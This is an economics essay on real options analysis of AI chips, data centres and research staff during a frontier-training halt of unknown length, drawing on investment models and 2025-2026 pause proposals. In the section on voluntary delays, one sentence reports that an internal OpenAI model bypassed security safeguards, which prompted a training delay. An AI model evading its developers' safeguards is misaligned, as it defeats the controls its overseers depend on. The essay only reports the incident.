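# Holding, Selling or Stopping: Real Options for AI Capacity During a Halt of Unknown Length

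## What a halt would force AI firms to decide

Real options analysis is the part of investment economics that deals with decisions a firm can postpone. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business step later, such as building a plant, restarting a mine or selling a ship. The right has value when the step is costly to undo and the firm expects to know more after waiting. Economists developed the theory largely with mines, oil fields and factories in mind, but it also applies to a halt in AI development, an idea from the debate over AI safety. A halt is a government order, with no known end date, that tells the companies training the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to stop training better ones. Other uses of AI, including running existing models, may stay legal. The companies would have to decide what to do with their chips, data centres and researchers.

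No government has imposed a binding halt on frontier training, so the evidence on how firms would behave in one is indirect. It comes from other industries, company accounts, chip prices and the partial or voluntary stops of 2026.

### The first day

A firm might enter the halt with a cluster of chips in a finished data centre, a second site half built, a commitment to buy next year's chips, and several hundred researchers on its payroll whose main work is now illegal.

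The firm can mothball the cluster, switching it off but paying for space, security and upkeep so that it can start again. It can redeploy the cluster to permitted work, such as answering customers' queries with existing models. It can lease the chips to somebody else for a fixed term, or sell them outright. At the half-built site, it can finish construction, stop work and keep the shell, or cancel and pay the penalties. Most firms would probably mix these options. A firm that mothballs its cluster can still sell the chips months later, but a sale may be impossible to reverse in that time because somebody else has the chips and the supplier has a long queue for new ones.

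Together, the firms' decisions determine how much computing power is available when the halt ends. This matters to the dispute over pausing AI because critics of a pause warn of an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as stored computing power, that could make progress jump when development resumes.

### What waiting is worth

In this example, whose figures are invented, a firm could sell a block of chips today for $55 million after selling costs, which is the chips' resale value. In a year the government will announce that the halt is either over or permanent, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. If the halt ends, chips the firm still holds will be worth $100 million to it, their resumption value. If the halt becomes permanent, they will be useless for frontier training, but a buyer will still pay $40 million. The holding cost, which is the yearly cost of keeping the chips ready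 minus whatever they earn in the meantime, is $4 million, paid now. The firm discounts next year's money at 10 per cent.

| Plan | Value today, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sell today | 55 |
| Keep the chips for training, whatever happens | (½ × 100 + ½ × 0) ÷ 1.10 − 4 = 41.5 |
| Wait a year, then train or sell | (½ × 100 + ½ × 40) ÷ 1.10 − 4 = 59.6 |

Waiting is worth $4.6 million more than selling today, because the firm can still sell next year if the news is bad. This gain from keeping the choice open is called the option value. A finance officer who only compares the chips' average worth for training ($41.5 million) with the buyer's offer ($55 million) will mistakenly sell today, because the comparison leaves out this value.

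The calculation leaves out what the firm originally paid for the chips. If it paid $80 million, it cannot recover $25 million of that whatever it does now. Economists call this a sunk cost, and an investment is irreversible to the extent that its cost is sunk. The risk of such a loss should make a firm careful about buying, but a loss it has already taken is irrelevant to whether it should sell.

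Selling can also be hard to reverse, and the result of the example depends on that. If the firm could buy the same chips back for $70 million on the day the halt ended, keeping them would save it only $70 million. Waiting would then be worth $46 million, and the firm should sell today for $55 million. With these figures, waiting is better than selling only if replacing the chips would cost more than about $90 million, including the profit lost while the firm queued for new ones.

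Waiting also makes sense only if the firm will learn something over the year. Otherwise, it spends $4 million while its chips lose value. The firm should sell if it puts the chance of resumption below about 42 per cent.

The $40 million resale price is probably the weakest number in the example. Once a halt looks permanent, many firms may try to sell similar chips in the same month. If the price then fell below about $30 million, waiting would be worse than selling at once. The example also assumes a single announcement on a known day, whereas a real halt may end at any time. The rule for holding or selling then depends on the resumption rate, which is the chance per year that the halt ends given that it has lasted until now.

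### Chips, buildings, contracts and people

Chips are the easiest part of a firm's capacity to sell, because they fit on a lorry and work for any owner with power and cooling. They are also expensive and short-lived. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a rough price in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the race to superhuman AI. They put sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000, or some $31,000 each. At that price, the chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 are worth about $3 billion. They also say that an AI chip's life cycle is typically only a few years, so a chip that sits idle for one year loses a good part of its working life.

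A data centre and its grid connection cannot be moved, so the firm can sell or lease the site only to somebody who wants that much power in that place. In normal times the obvious buyer or tenant is another AI company, but a halt would hit all AI companies at once. But the building and grid connection outlast several generations of chips, so a few idle years do less damage to them than to chips. At a half-built site, the money already spent is gone, so the firm need only compare the cost of finishing with what the finished site would be worth.

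An AI firm's contracts to buy chips, rent space or take electricity stay in force during a halt unless their terms excuse the firm. The firm can keep paying, pay to get out, or find someone else to take over the contract. Getting out of a supply contract also means giving up a place in the supplier's queue, which the firm may want back later.

A firm cannot mothball its researchers. It can pay them to do other work, but they can leave, and a rival or another industry may want them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom likely hundreds are critical to frontier work. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. A firm could therefore keep all its chips through a two-year halt and still be unable to restart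 because forty people had left.

### The halts on offer in 2025 and 2026

Much of what the 2026 debate called "pacing" stops short of a halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. The best-known call for pacing came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argued in September for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he outlined possible legislation but still called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

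His plan includes a waiting period. The passage reproduced in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially and lets a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. During the wait, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, but it may keep training and use the new model for other things. Little capacity would stand idle. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that research carries on with the best model already in use. A firm would be unlikely to sell chips over this unless it expected the agency to keep extending the wait.

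Under Amodei's outline, the government could also block internal training that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. The company concerned would then face a halt with no set end date, possibly while its rivals carried on.

Another proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would make redeployment itself the rule, with companies shifting computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, that research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing, the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the idle share stays at 7 per cent. The chips remain in place and earn money if customers want that much more of the existing models at a decent price.

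*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", which would temporarily halt training above a set amount of computation. On 6 December 2026, US Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China, as Popli (2026) reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Under the building freeze, a firm with a half-finished site could no longer choose to finish it. Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If those failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, so a firm's decisions during the pause would depend on how it expected the negotiations to go.

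MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. The treaty has unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues write that the halt could last decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus on the methods, and strong controls on misuse. A firm would know roughly what had to happen before the halt ended, but not when it would happen. Review conferences every three years would at least give it dates on which to expect news.

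*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a Senate proposal to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. If such a ban covered a firm's training plans, the firm could resume them only after a repeal.

| Proposal | Running existing models | Selling chips | Making chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Legal | Unaffected, though he wants export controls on China kept | Unaffected |
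| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Not the target, but some of the hardware controls could restrict it | Legal within licences and export controls | Legal within production quotas |
| Slotkin's call (Popli) | Not on her list of things to pause | Powerful chips barred from sale to China | Not on her list |
| MIRI draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Legal under monitoring | Presumed approved between member states, presumed refused to others | Legal under monitoring, with possible yearly caps |

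Several clauses of the MIRI draft would change the calculation in the chip example. The draft restricts research into better AI chips, so existing ones would go out of date more slowly and should hold their price. Caps on new production would also support prices. But every transfer would need 14 days' notice and official approval, and firms could not sell to most buyers outside the treaty, so the market would be smaller. Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between chips so that a cluster could run models but not train them, and the firm would have to reverse this before restarting.

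Redeployment depends more than any other option on the exact terms of a halt. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, the draft treaty would require its owner to switch it off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper on how to enforce a halt, separates limits on training from limits on inference, which means running a finished model. It argues that once dangerous systems exist, governance would have to focus on inference. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models did not obviously speed up AI research enough to make this pressing. Amodei's waiting period, a year later, assumes that new models do. So a firm that plans to serve customers during a halt should not treat that income as safe.

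The closest a government has come to imposing a halt was on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its newest models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order. The order stopped the company from running finished models but left training alone, which is the opposite of how a halt would limit a firm's options. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none sets out in full when operation may resume. Congress has passed no law for stopping AI.

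Companies have delayed training voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards, and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January 2027. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismissed this offer as hopelessly inadequate. In all these cases the company decides when to resume, so it has little reason to sell capacity.

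## Standard models of building, idling and scrapping

In the chip example, the firm waited for one announcement on a known day. For most businesses, the price of what they sell keeps changing, and the standard real-options models cover that situation. The firm picks a trigger, a level of price or value at which it will act, and does nothing until the market reaches it. A company considering a new data centre needs a trigger for building it, while a company that already owns one needs triggers for switching it off, restarting it and getting rid of it.

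### The building trigger

McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out the basic rule for building. In their model, a firm can pay a fixed cost, I, at any time for a project worth V, the present value of everything the project would earn if the firm built it today. The firm knows today's V but not next year's, because V moves like a share price, with each percentage change random and independent of earlier ones. The firm cannot get I back once it has spent it, and the opportunity to build never expires.

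Suppose the firm decides to build when V first reaches some level C. It will then make a profit of C − I. A higher C means a bigger profit, but a longer wait and perhaps an endless one. In the working-paper version, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), the discount for this wait takes a simple form. A dollar that arrives when V first reaches C is worth (V/C)^b today, so the whole plan is worth

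(C − I) × (V/C)^b.

The level of C that makes this as large as possible is the trigger, V*:

V* = I × b/(b − 1), where b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √[((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²].

Here r is the interest rate on a safe investment, and s is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its percentage changes over a year. The payout rate, d, is what the firm gives up each year by not yet owning the project, as a share of V. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a survey of this research, gives the example of an apartment building. Someone who holds only the right to build it misses the rent, and d is that rent as a share of the building's value. If d were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never build.

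With r and d both at 4 per cent and s at 20 per cent, b is 2, and the firm should wait until V is twice the cost. Take a project that costs $100 million and is worth $100 million today. Building it now earns nothing. A plan to build when the project's value reaches $150 million is worth 50 × (100/150)², or $22.2 million today. A plan to build at $200 million is worth 100 × (100/200)², or $25 million. Waiting for $300 million lowers the plan's value to $22.2 million, because the firm waits too long for the larger profit.

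The next table shows the ratio of value to cost that a project must reach before the firm builds, with r fixed at 4 per cent.

| Volatility (s) | Payout rate (d) of 4% | Payout rate (d) of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.28 |

Business schools usually teach that a firm should build whenever V exceeds I, which would put 1.00 in every cell. A volatility of 20 per cent is not unusual. McDonald and Siegel use that figure for the stock market as a whole, and Pindyck notes that the volatility of a single project in a volatile market can easily exceed 20 or 30 per cent. Waiting can be worthwhile even when a project's value is shrinking. McDonald and Siegel found that a firm expecting V to fall by a quarter over the next year might still do best to wait until V was as much as 20 per cent above the cost.

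Higher volatility makes the right to build more valuable but makes the firm less willing to use it. Pindyck thinks this explains what oil companies did in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict, yet the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. An AI company facing a possible halt might likewise pay well for land with a grid connection and leave it empty.

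The same mathematics covers selling, except that the firm gives up a project of uncertain value and receives a fixed resale price. If r and d are again 4 per cent and s is 20 per cent, the firm should sell only when the value of keeping the project has fallen to half the resale price. At 40 per cent volatility, it should wait until that value has fallen to about 27 per cent of the resale price. These figures are for a project that still earns money. An idle cluster earns none, so d is zero and the selling points rise to two-thirds and one-third of the resale price, and upkeep would raise them further.

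### The bad news principle

Pindyck's simplest example shows why waiting can pay. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building today is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386.

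If the good price rises from $150 to $300, both plans gain $750, and waiting is still better by $86. The good price doesn't affect the choice because the firm ends up with the factory under either plan if the news is good. But raising the bad price from $50 to $70 makes building today the better plan by about $14.

Economists call this the bad news principle, after work by Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, the working paper that led to his 1983 article, that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that it will regret investing multiplied by the expected size of that regret. Delay costs the widget maker about $27, because it misses $100 of sales but saves about $73 in interest on the $800. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only $550, a loss of $250.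 An even chance of that loss a year from now amounts to about $114 today. Subtracting the $27 cost of delay leaves the same $86.

*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* reaches a similar result for models in which prices move continuously. The building trigger can stay the same when only the highest possible profits change.

For a firm deciding whether to sell, the possible good news matters rather than the bad. In the chip example, waiting a year cost $22.6 million: $4 million to hold the chips and $18.6 million in lost resale value. But there was an even chance that the halt would end, and a firm that had sold for $40 million would then have given up chips worth $100 million to it. Avoiding that risk was worth $27.3 million in present value, so waiting came out ahead by $4.6 million. The resale price affects this calculation because it sets the cost of waiting, but how little use the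 chips would be for training under a permanent halt does not, since the firm would sell them in that case.

Bernanke's example is close to the problem of a halt. Energy exporters form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which do very well if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which do moderately well either way. They can also hold their money and earn nothing. Bernanke shows that they may hold it even if they care only about average returns and both kinds of machine have a guaranteed positive return. Suppose the cartel has an even chance of surviving each period, and money a period away is worth 90 per cent of money now. Nobody invests if the energy-saving machine earns less than 82 per cent of what the energy-hungry one would earn without the cartel, and if, while the cartel lasts, the energy-hungry machine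 earns less than 82 per cent of what the energy-saving one does.

In the model, investors become more convinced each year that the cartel is permanent, and eventually they put all the money they have saved into energy-saving machines at once. An AI company might similarly delay investing if it had to choose between hardware built for training and hardware built for serving customers.

### Mines, tankers and the option to idle

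Models of an existing facility use the price of its output instead of its total value. Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $100 to build and $10 a year to run, and makes one unit a year. As before, r and d are 4 per cent. Without uncertainty, the firm should build once the price reaches $14, which covers the running cost and $4 of interest on the $100. The trigger price rises to $23.80 at 20 per cent volatility and $34.90 at 40 per cent.

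Those figures assume that the owner can stop and restart the factory free of charge whenever the price crosses $10. This is rarely true of real facilities. In 1985, Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz studied the problem for a copper mine. An unused mine can flood or cave in, so the owner has to pay for upkeep. Reopening costs a good deal more, and closing permanently means paying to restore the land. The best decision therefore depends on whether the mine is open or closed as well as on the copper price. At a middling price, the owner should leave the mine in its current state, whether open or closed.

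In 1989 Avinash Dixit simplified the problem to two moves, entering an industry and leaving it, each with a cost that the firm cannot recover. Without uncertainty, a firm would enter when the price covered its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry. It would leave when its losses exceeded the interest on the cost of exit. Uncertainty raises the price that triggers entry and lowers the price that triggers exit. Between these two prices, in the range of inaction, firms neither enter nor leave. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) extends the analysis to oil tankers, which an owner can order, lay up, reactivate and scrap, with a separate trigger for each decision.

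*Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) describes a fairly intuitive way to find such triggers in the entry and exit model. The method is to write the firm's expected value as a function of any pair of trigger prices, then find the pair that maximizes it.

The table below gives these models' triggers for Pindyck's factory at 20 per cent volatility, except in the first row. The upkeep cost, restart cost and resale price are invented. Switching off costs nothing, and a firm that abandons the factory can build a new one later for another $100.

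| Case | Build at | Idle at | Restart at | Give up at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, no resale value | $14.00 | – | – | $10.00 |
| Free to stop and restart | $23.80 | $10.00 | $10.00 | Never |
| Cannot idle, no resale value | $24.60 | – | – | $6.10 |
| Cannot idle, resale value $50 | $22.30 | – | – | $7.90 |
| Upkeep $1 a year, restart $10, no resale value | $24.50 | $6.70 | $12.90 | $5.00 |
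| Upkeep $1.50 a year, restart $10, no resale value | $24.50 | $6.30 | $12.30 | $5.70 |
| Upkeep $2 a year, restart $10, no resale value | $24.60 | Never | – | $6.10 |

In the third row, the owner keeps the factory running until it loses almost $4 on every $10 of running costs, because getting back in after giving it up would cost another $100. Resale value makes the owner quicker to build and quicker to quit. If the owner could get back the full $100, both triggers would be $14, and there would be no reason to delay either decision.

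An owner who can mothball the factory has a cheaper way to cut losses. With upkeep at $1, idling saves money once the price drops below $9. But restarting costs $10 and the price may soon reverse, so the owner keeps the factory running until the price falls to $6.70 and, once it is idle, doesn't restart it until the price reaches $12.90.

The owner never mothballs the factory if upkeep or restarting costs too much. With a restart cost of $10, the owner will mothball only if upkeep is below about $1.80 a year, less than a fifth of the running cost. If upkeep is $1 a year, restarting must cost less than about $30. Above those limits, the owner runs the factory at a loss for a while and then abandons it.

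A high resale price has the same effect. If the factory would fetch $50, the owner sells it when the output price falls to $7.90, before that price gets low enough to make idling worthwhile. This holds even if upkeep is free, because an idle factory ties up $50 that could earn interest elsewhere.

On this logic, an AI company would mothball its building and grid connection first, since they cost little to keep and have few buyers. Chips are poor candidates for mothballing as long as they sell well. Their short lives weaken the case for keeping them further, because the factory in Pindyck's model lasts for ever.

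### Why a short shock can leave a lasting mark

Suppose a factory's output sells for $12, and no firm builds at that price. The price then jumps to $25, a firm builds a factory, and the price drops back to $12. The factory stays open, so there is one more factory than before even though the price is the same. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning an effect that outlasts its cause.

It also works in the other direction. Suppose a factory with upkeep of $1 is running at a price of $12. If the price dips to $6.50 and returns to $12, the owner switches the factory off and does not restart it, because $12 is below the restart trigger, though it can still be restarted later at a cost of $10. If the price dips $1.60 further, to $4.90, the owner scraps the factory, and nobody will replace it until the price passes $24.50.

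Pindyck gives the example of copper. Companies opened many mines in the 1970s, when copper was expensive. They kept many of them open in the mid-1980s, even though the inflation-adjusted price was the lowest since the Great Depression, and this helped to push the price down further. Pindyck also uses hysteresis to explain why America's trade deficit persisted after the dollar weakened in the 1980s. Foreign firms that had paid to enter the American market while the dollar was strong had little reason to leave.

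These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Mine owners might also have kept digging out of optimism, or because managers did not want to admit a mistake. Pindyck himself called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing" in 1990.

Research may not follow this pattern. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a firm that is unsure both whether its research will succeed and what success would be worth. As in Dixit's model, the firm is slow to start, but it may then abandon the project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. If that applies to AI, a company might keep its data centres through a downturn but drop its research projects.

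### Objections to the method

The $24.50 trigger is less precise than it looks. The calculation needs a volatility, a payout rate and a description of how prices move, and Pindyck concedes that a firm may not know any of them well. A firm can estimate the figures for copper or oil from spot and futures prices, but for a new kind of product it may have little data to use.

Choosing a discount rate is a related problem. Option pricing removes the need to guess the rate if a traded asset rises and falls exactly in step with the project's value, as copper nearly does for a copper mine. When no such asset exists, Pindyck writes, no theory gives the correct rate without strong assumptions about how much risk the owners will accept. The value of frontier training capacity during a halt would depend largely on a political decision, and it is hard to think of a traded asset that tracks such a decision.

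Pindyck replies that a firm can solve the model again with other figures and see how much the answer changes. Even a rough range is better than treating an irreversible investment as reversible. That defence is fair if people do the checks, but according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026), they mostly do them badly. Its review of 131 journal articles found that researchers rely heavily on changing one input at a time. In a wider search of the literature, methods that vary all the inputs together were mentioned in the title, abstract or keywords of fewer than 1 per cent of publications.

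The effects of volatility and the payout rate on the building trigger can't be measured separately and then added. The trigger starts at 2.00 times the cost. Raising volatility alone from 20 to 40 per cent adds 1.73, and raising the payout rate alone from 4 to 8 per cent subtracts 0.61. Adding these changes to the starting value gives a trigger of 3.12, but raising both rates together gives 2.28.

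A different complaint is that managers see options everywhere. *Real Options Analysis: Where are the Emperor's Clothes?* recounts that Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977 and that industry took serious interest only from the mid-1990s, starting with oil and gas. Once the term had spread, almost any project with a second phase could be called an option. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, object that a series of investments is not an option merely because it is staged. An option is valuable because its owner can abandon it when things go badly, which requires some way of knowing when they have. A firm that keeps finding new goals as it explores always has another reason to continue. It can set strict rules for stopping, but it may then throw away useful discoveries.

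Two replies appeared in the same year. In *Real options pricing and organizations* (2004), Kogut and Kulatilaka accept that managers have biases but argue that firms which ignored option-like investments would suffer for it, so organisations develop rules of thumb that preserve the basic insight. *Real options as engines of choice and heterogeneity* (2004) goes further, arguing that option value exists wherever a firm has future choices and a chance of privileged access to the results, and that narrower limits contradict the theory. In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal object that the critics treat the difficulty as only a problem of implementation. They distinguish an investment that gives a firm first call on a known list of follow-up projects from an experiment that turns up new projects.

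Adner and Levinthal have the stronger argument about research. The replies show that open-ended exploration can have option value, which few would deny. They show less convincingly that a firm will give up at the right moment, and the models' numbers depend on that. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a paper on when companies should adopt AI, Tewari (2026) draws a usable test from the dispute. A true option needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision when the time comes.

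A cluster of chips passes this test easily, because the owner can sell it at a market price and the loss is limited to the chips' value and their upkeep. It is less clear that a research group passes if it moves to permitted work during a halt. The group will probably find interesting things to do, and its managers may never ask whether keeping it together for frontier training still makes sense.

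### What changes when the activity is illegal

In all these models, the firm restarts work when the price rises high enough. The idle factory, for example, reopens at $12.90. Under a halt, the owner of a training cluster is not allowed to restart, however high the price, so the cluster could stand idle even while demand for better AI models is at a record high.

Prices in these models move by percentages, so a price that reaches zero never recovers. Modeling a halt as a price of zero therefore gives the silly result that the firm should take whatever a buyer offers on the first day.

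One version of McDonald and Siegel's model comes closer to describing a ban. In it, the value of a project that the firm has not yet built can drop to zero without warning and stay there. This risk acts like a higher interest rate. With r and d at 4 per cent, volatility at 20 per cent and a 10 per cent yearly chance of a wipe-out, the firm should build when V is about 1.46 times the cost instead of twice, because the opportunity may vanish while it waits. This does not mean that the threat of a ban would speed up building, since the threat would also lower today's V, which the result takes as given. The model also describes a permanent ban that has not yet happened, whereas a firm in the middle of a halt needs to value idle capacity when training may become legal again on an unknown date.

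News about a halt also arrives differently from news about prices. When the copper price falls by half, it usually does so in steps, and mine owners can reconsider at each one. A government can order or lift a halt overnight, and months might pass in between with no news. Bernanke's cartel resembles a halt more than a copper price does in this respect, since it either exists or has gone. But the cartel only makes some investments less profitable, whereas a halt forbids them.

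The price models still fit the work that stays legal. A company that uses its training chips to answer customers' queries sells that service at a changing price and has to decide when the income no longer justifies the electricity. The models apply again to the halted work once a halt ends. If the output of the factory with $1 upkeep then sold for $15, an owner who had kept it idle would restart at once, while one who had scrapped it would wait for $24.50 before rebuilding.

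## A model of a halt whose end is unknown

During a halt, a firm needs a rule based on the chance that training becomes legal again, rather than on a price trigger. The model below is an illustration built from standard parts, with invented figures. In the model, the halt ends at a random moment, and the resumption rate, L, stays the same however long the halt has lasted. A halt in its third year is therefore as likely to end next month as one that began yesterday.

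If the resumption rate L is 1 a year, the chance that the halt ends in any given month is about 8 per cent. The chance that it ends within a year is 63 per cent rather than 100, because the rate applies only while the halt continues. The expected length of the halt is 1/L, or one year.

### The hold-or-sell rule

Let S be the chips' resale value, V their resumption value and c the yearly holding cost, which is negative if the chips earn more than they cost to keep. The interest rate is r. As the chips age, S, V and c all shrink at the same yearly rate, d. (V and d had different meanings in the formula for the building trigger.)

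Suppose the firm puts off a sale for a short time. There is a chance that the halt ends in that time, and the firm then has something worth V instead of S. At a yearly rate, this chance is worth L(V − S). The delay costs the firm c in upkeep, rS in interest it could have earned on the sale money, and dS in lost resale value. It should therefore hold when

L(V − S) ≥ c + (r + d)S.

Valuing the whole plan gives the same answer. A firm that holds until the halt ends can expect LV a year from the chance of resumption, minus c. This stream shrinks at rate d, stops at rate L and is discounted at rate r, so holding is worth

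(LV − c)/(L + r + d).

Setting this value equal to or above S and rearranging gives the rule.

If S = 100, V = 180, r = 10 per cent and d = 30 per cent, interest and ageing cost the firm 40 a year. With upkeep of another 10, waiting costs 50 a year, and the end of the halt would bring a gain of 80. The firm should hold if L is at least 50/80, or 0.625, which means an expected halt of 1.6 years or less. At L = 1, holding is worth about 121, or 21 more than selling.

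Redeploying the chips lets the firm hold them for much longer. If they earn a net 15 a year from permitted work, waiting costs 25 a year and the limit doubles to 3.2 years. At a net 40 a year, the income would cover interest and ageing, and the firm could hold through a permanent halt without regretting it.

In this version of the model, a firm that should hold on the first day should still hold in the tenth year, because its prospects have not changed. A firm that should sell should do so at once. The option to sell later adds no value because the firm learns only that the halt is still on by waiting.

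A firm need not treat all its chips alike. Those at the core of a cluster needed for a quick restart may be worth 180 at resumption, while the rest are worth 140. The gain from holding the rest is only 40, so holding them is worthwhile only if L is at least 1.25. At L = 1, the firm should keep the core and sell the rest.

### Why chips in hand could be worth 180

The result depends heavily on the gap between V and S, which exists only if chips are expensive or slow to replace. Here the firm might have to pay 120 for a replacement, including installation, and lose 60 in profit while waiting for delivery. If suppliers could deliver immediately, V would be 120, and the firm should hold only if it expected the halt to last less than about five months.

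If the firm could instantly buy the chips back for 100, V would equal S and the left side of the rule would be zero. Holding would then make sense only if permitted work earned at least 40 a year. V also cannot exceed what the firm could earn by training with the chips. A firm whose models have fallen far behind during the halt may have no use for its old cluster, even if the queue for new chips is long.

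The assumption that everything loses value at 30 per cent a year suits chips better than buildings. If a data centre and its grid connection kept their value (d = 0) and the other figures stayed the same, the limit would be four years instead of 1.6.

S and V may also fall at different rates. Suppose V falls at 60 per cent a year as new designs make old chips obsolete for training, while S, their resale price for serving customers, falls at 30 per cent. With L = 1, the firm should hold at first. After about seven months, V will be less than one and a half times S, and the firm should sell even though the halt is no less likely to end.

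A research team has no resale value, so S is zero and the rule becomes LV ≥ c. The firm should keep the team if the yearly chance of resumption times the team's value at resumption is at least the team's yearly pay minus the value of its other work. A team with a net cost of 50 a year and a resumption value of 180 is worth keeping if the expected halt is no longer than 3.6 years. If people leave at a steady rate, the team is worth less at the start, but the limit stays the same because the firm also stops paying those who leave. The limit no longer holds if the few who leave are people the others cannot work without.

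### Why an uncertain date favours holding

If a government announces the halt's end date in advance, the firm should hold for a shorter time. When the halt is known to last T years, holding is worth Ve^(−(r+d)T), minus the holding costs until then. The table compares the longest halt for which holding pays in each case.

| Yearly holding cost | Random end: longest expected halt | Fixed end: longest halt |
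|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 0 | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| −15 (redeployment earns money) | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |

The difference arises because the chips lose more value in the first year than in the third, so an early end helps the firm more than an equally late end hurts it. If the halt will certainly last 1.6 years, the chips' value at resumption is 95, and holding is worth only 83 after upkeep (all values are in today's money). If the halt has an even chance of lasting 0.2 years or three years, it still lasts 1.6 years on average, but the chips' value at resumption is either 166 or 54, an average of 110. Holding is then worth slightly more than 100 after upkeep.

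That figure assumes the firm holds to the end in both cases. But the firm would know after 0.2 years which kind of halt it faced, and could sell if it was the worse kind. With this option, holding is worth about 127.

A time lottery is a reward of fixed size that arrives on a random date. Under the standard theory of discounting, people should prefer a time lottery to receiving the same reward on its average date. But some people prefer the certain date, and DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, work out how the theory could be changed to allow for that. A manager with this preference might sell chips that the firm should keep under the hold-or-sell rule. Selling would not necessarily be a mistake, since a firm with bills to pay may have good reason to want a date it can plan around, which the rule does not take into account.

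### When the halt may never end

So far the firm has been sure that the halt is temporary. Suppose instead that the firm is 90 per cent sure. L is 1 if the halt is temporary and zero if it is permanent. The effective resumption rate is p, the probability the firm gives to the halt being temporary, multiplied by the value of L for a temporary halt, so it starts at 0.9.

Every month without resumption is evidence that the halt is permanent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability p that the halt is temporary falls at the rate Lp(1 − p). The odds that it is temporary start at 9 to 1 and shrink by 63 per cent a year. With a holding cost of 10, the firm should sell once the effective rate, Lp, falls below 0.625. Since L is 1, this happens when p reaches 62.5 per cent, after about 1.7 years.

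The firm then sells its chips for about 60, although it still thinks the halt is more likely to be temporary than permanent. At the start, the chance of the halt lasting this long is about 27 per cent. The plan is worth 111 on the first day, compared with 100 for selling at once and about 107 for holding without the right to sell later. The right to sell has value now because the firm learns more about whether the halt is permanent as it waits.

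The table shows how long the firm should hold before selling, for different initial beliefs.

| Initial belief that the halt is temporary | Holding costs 10 a year | Redeployment earns 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Sell at once | 0.8 years |
| 70% | 0.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 99% | 4.1 years | 5.4 years |

Two firms with identical chips could thus sell them years apart because one was 90 per cent sure and the other 99 per cent. Either firm would probably struggle to justify so precise a figure.

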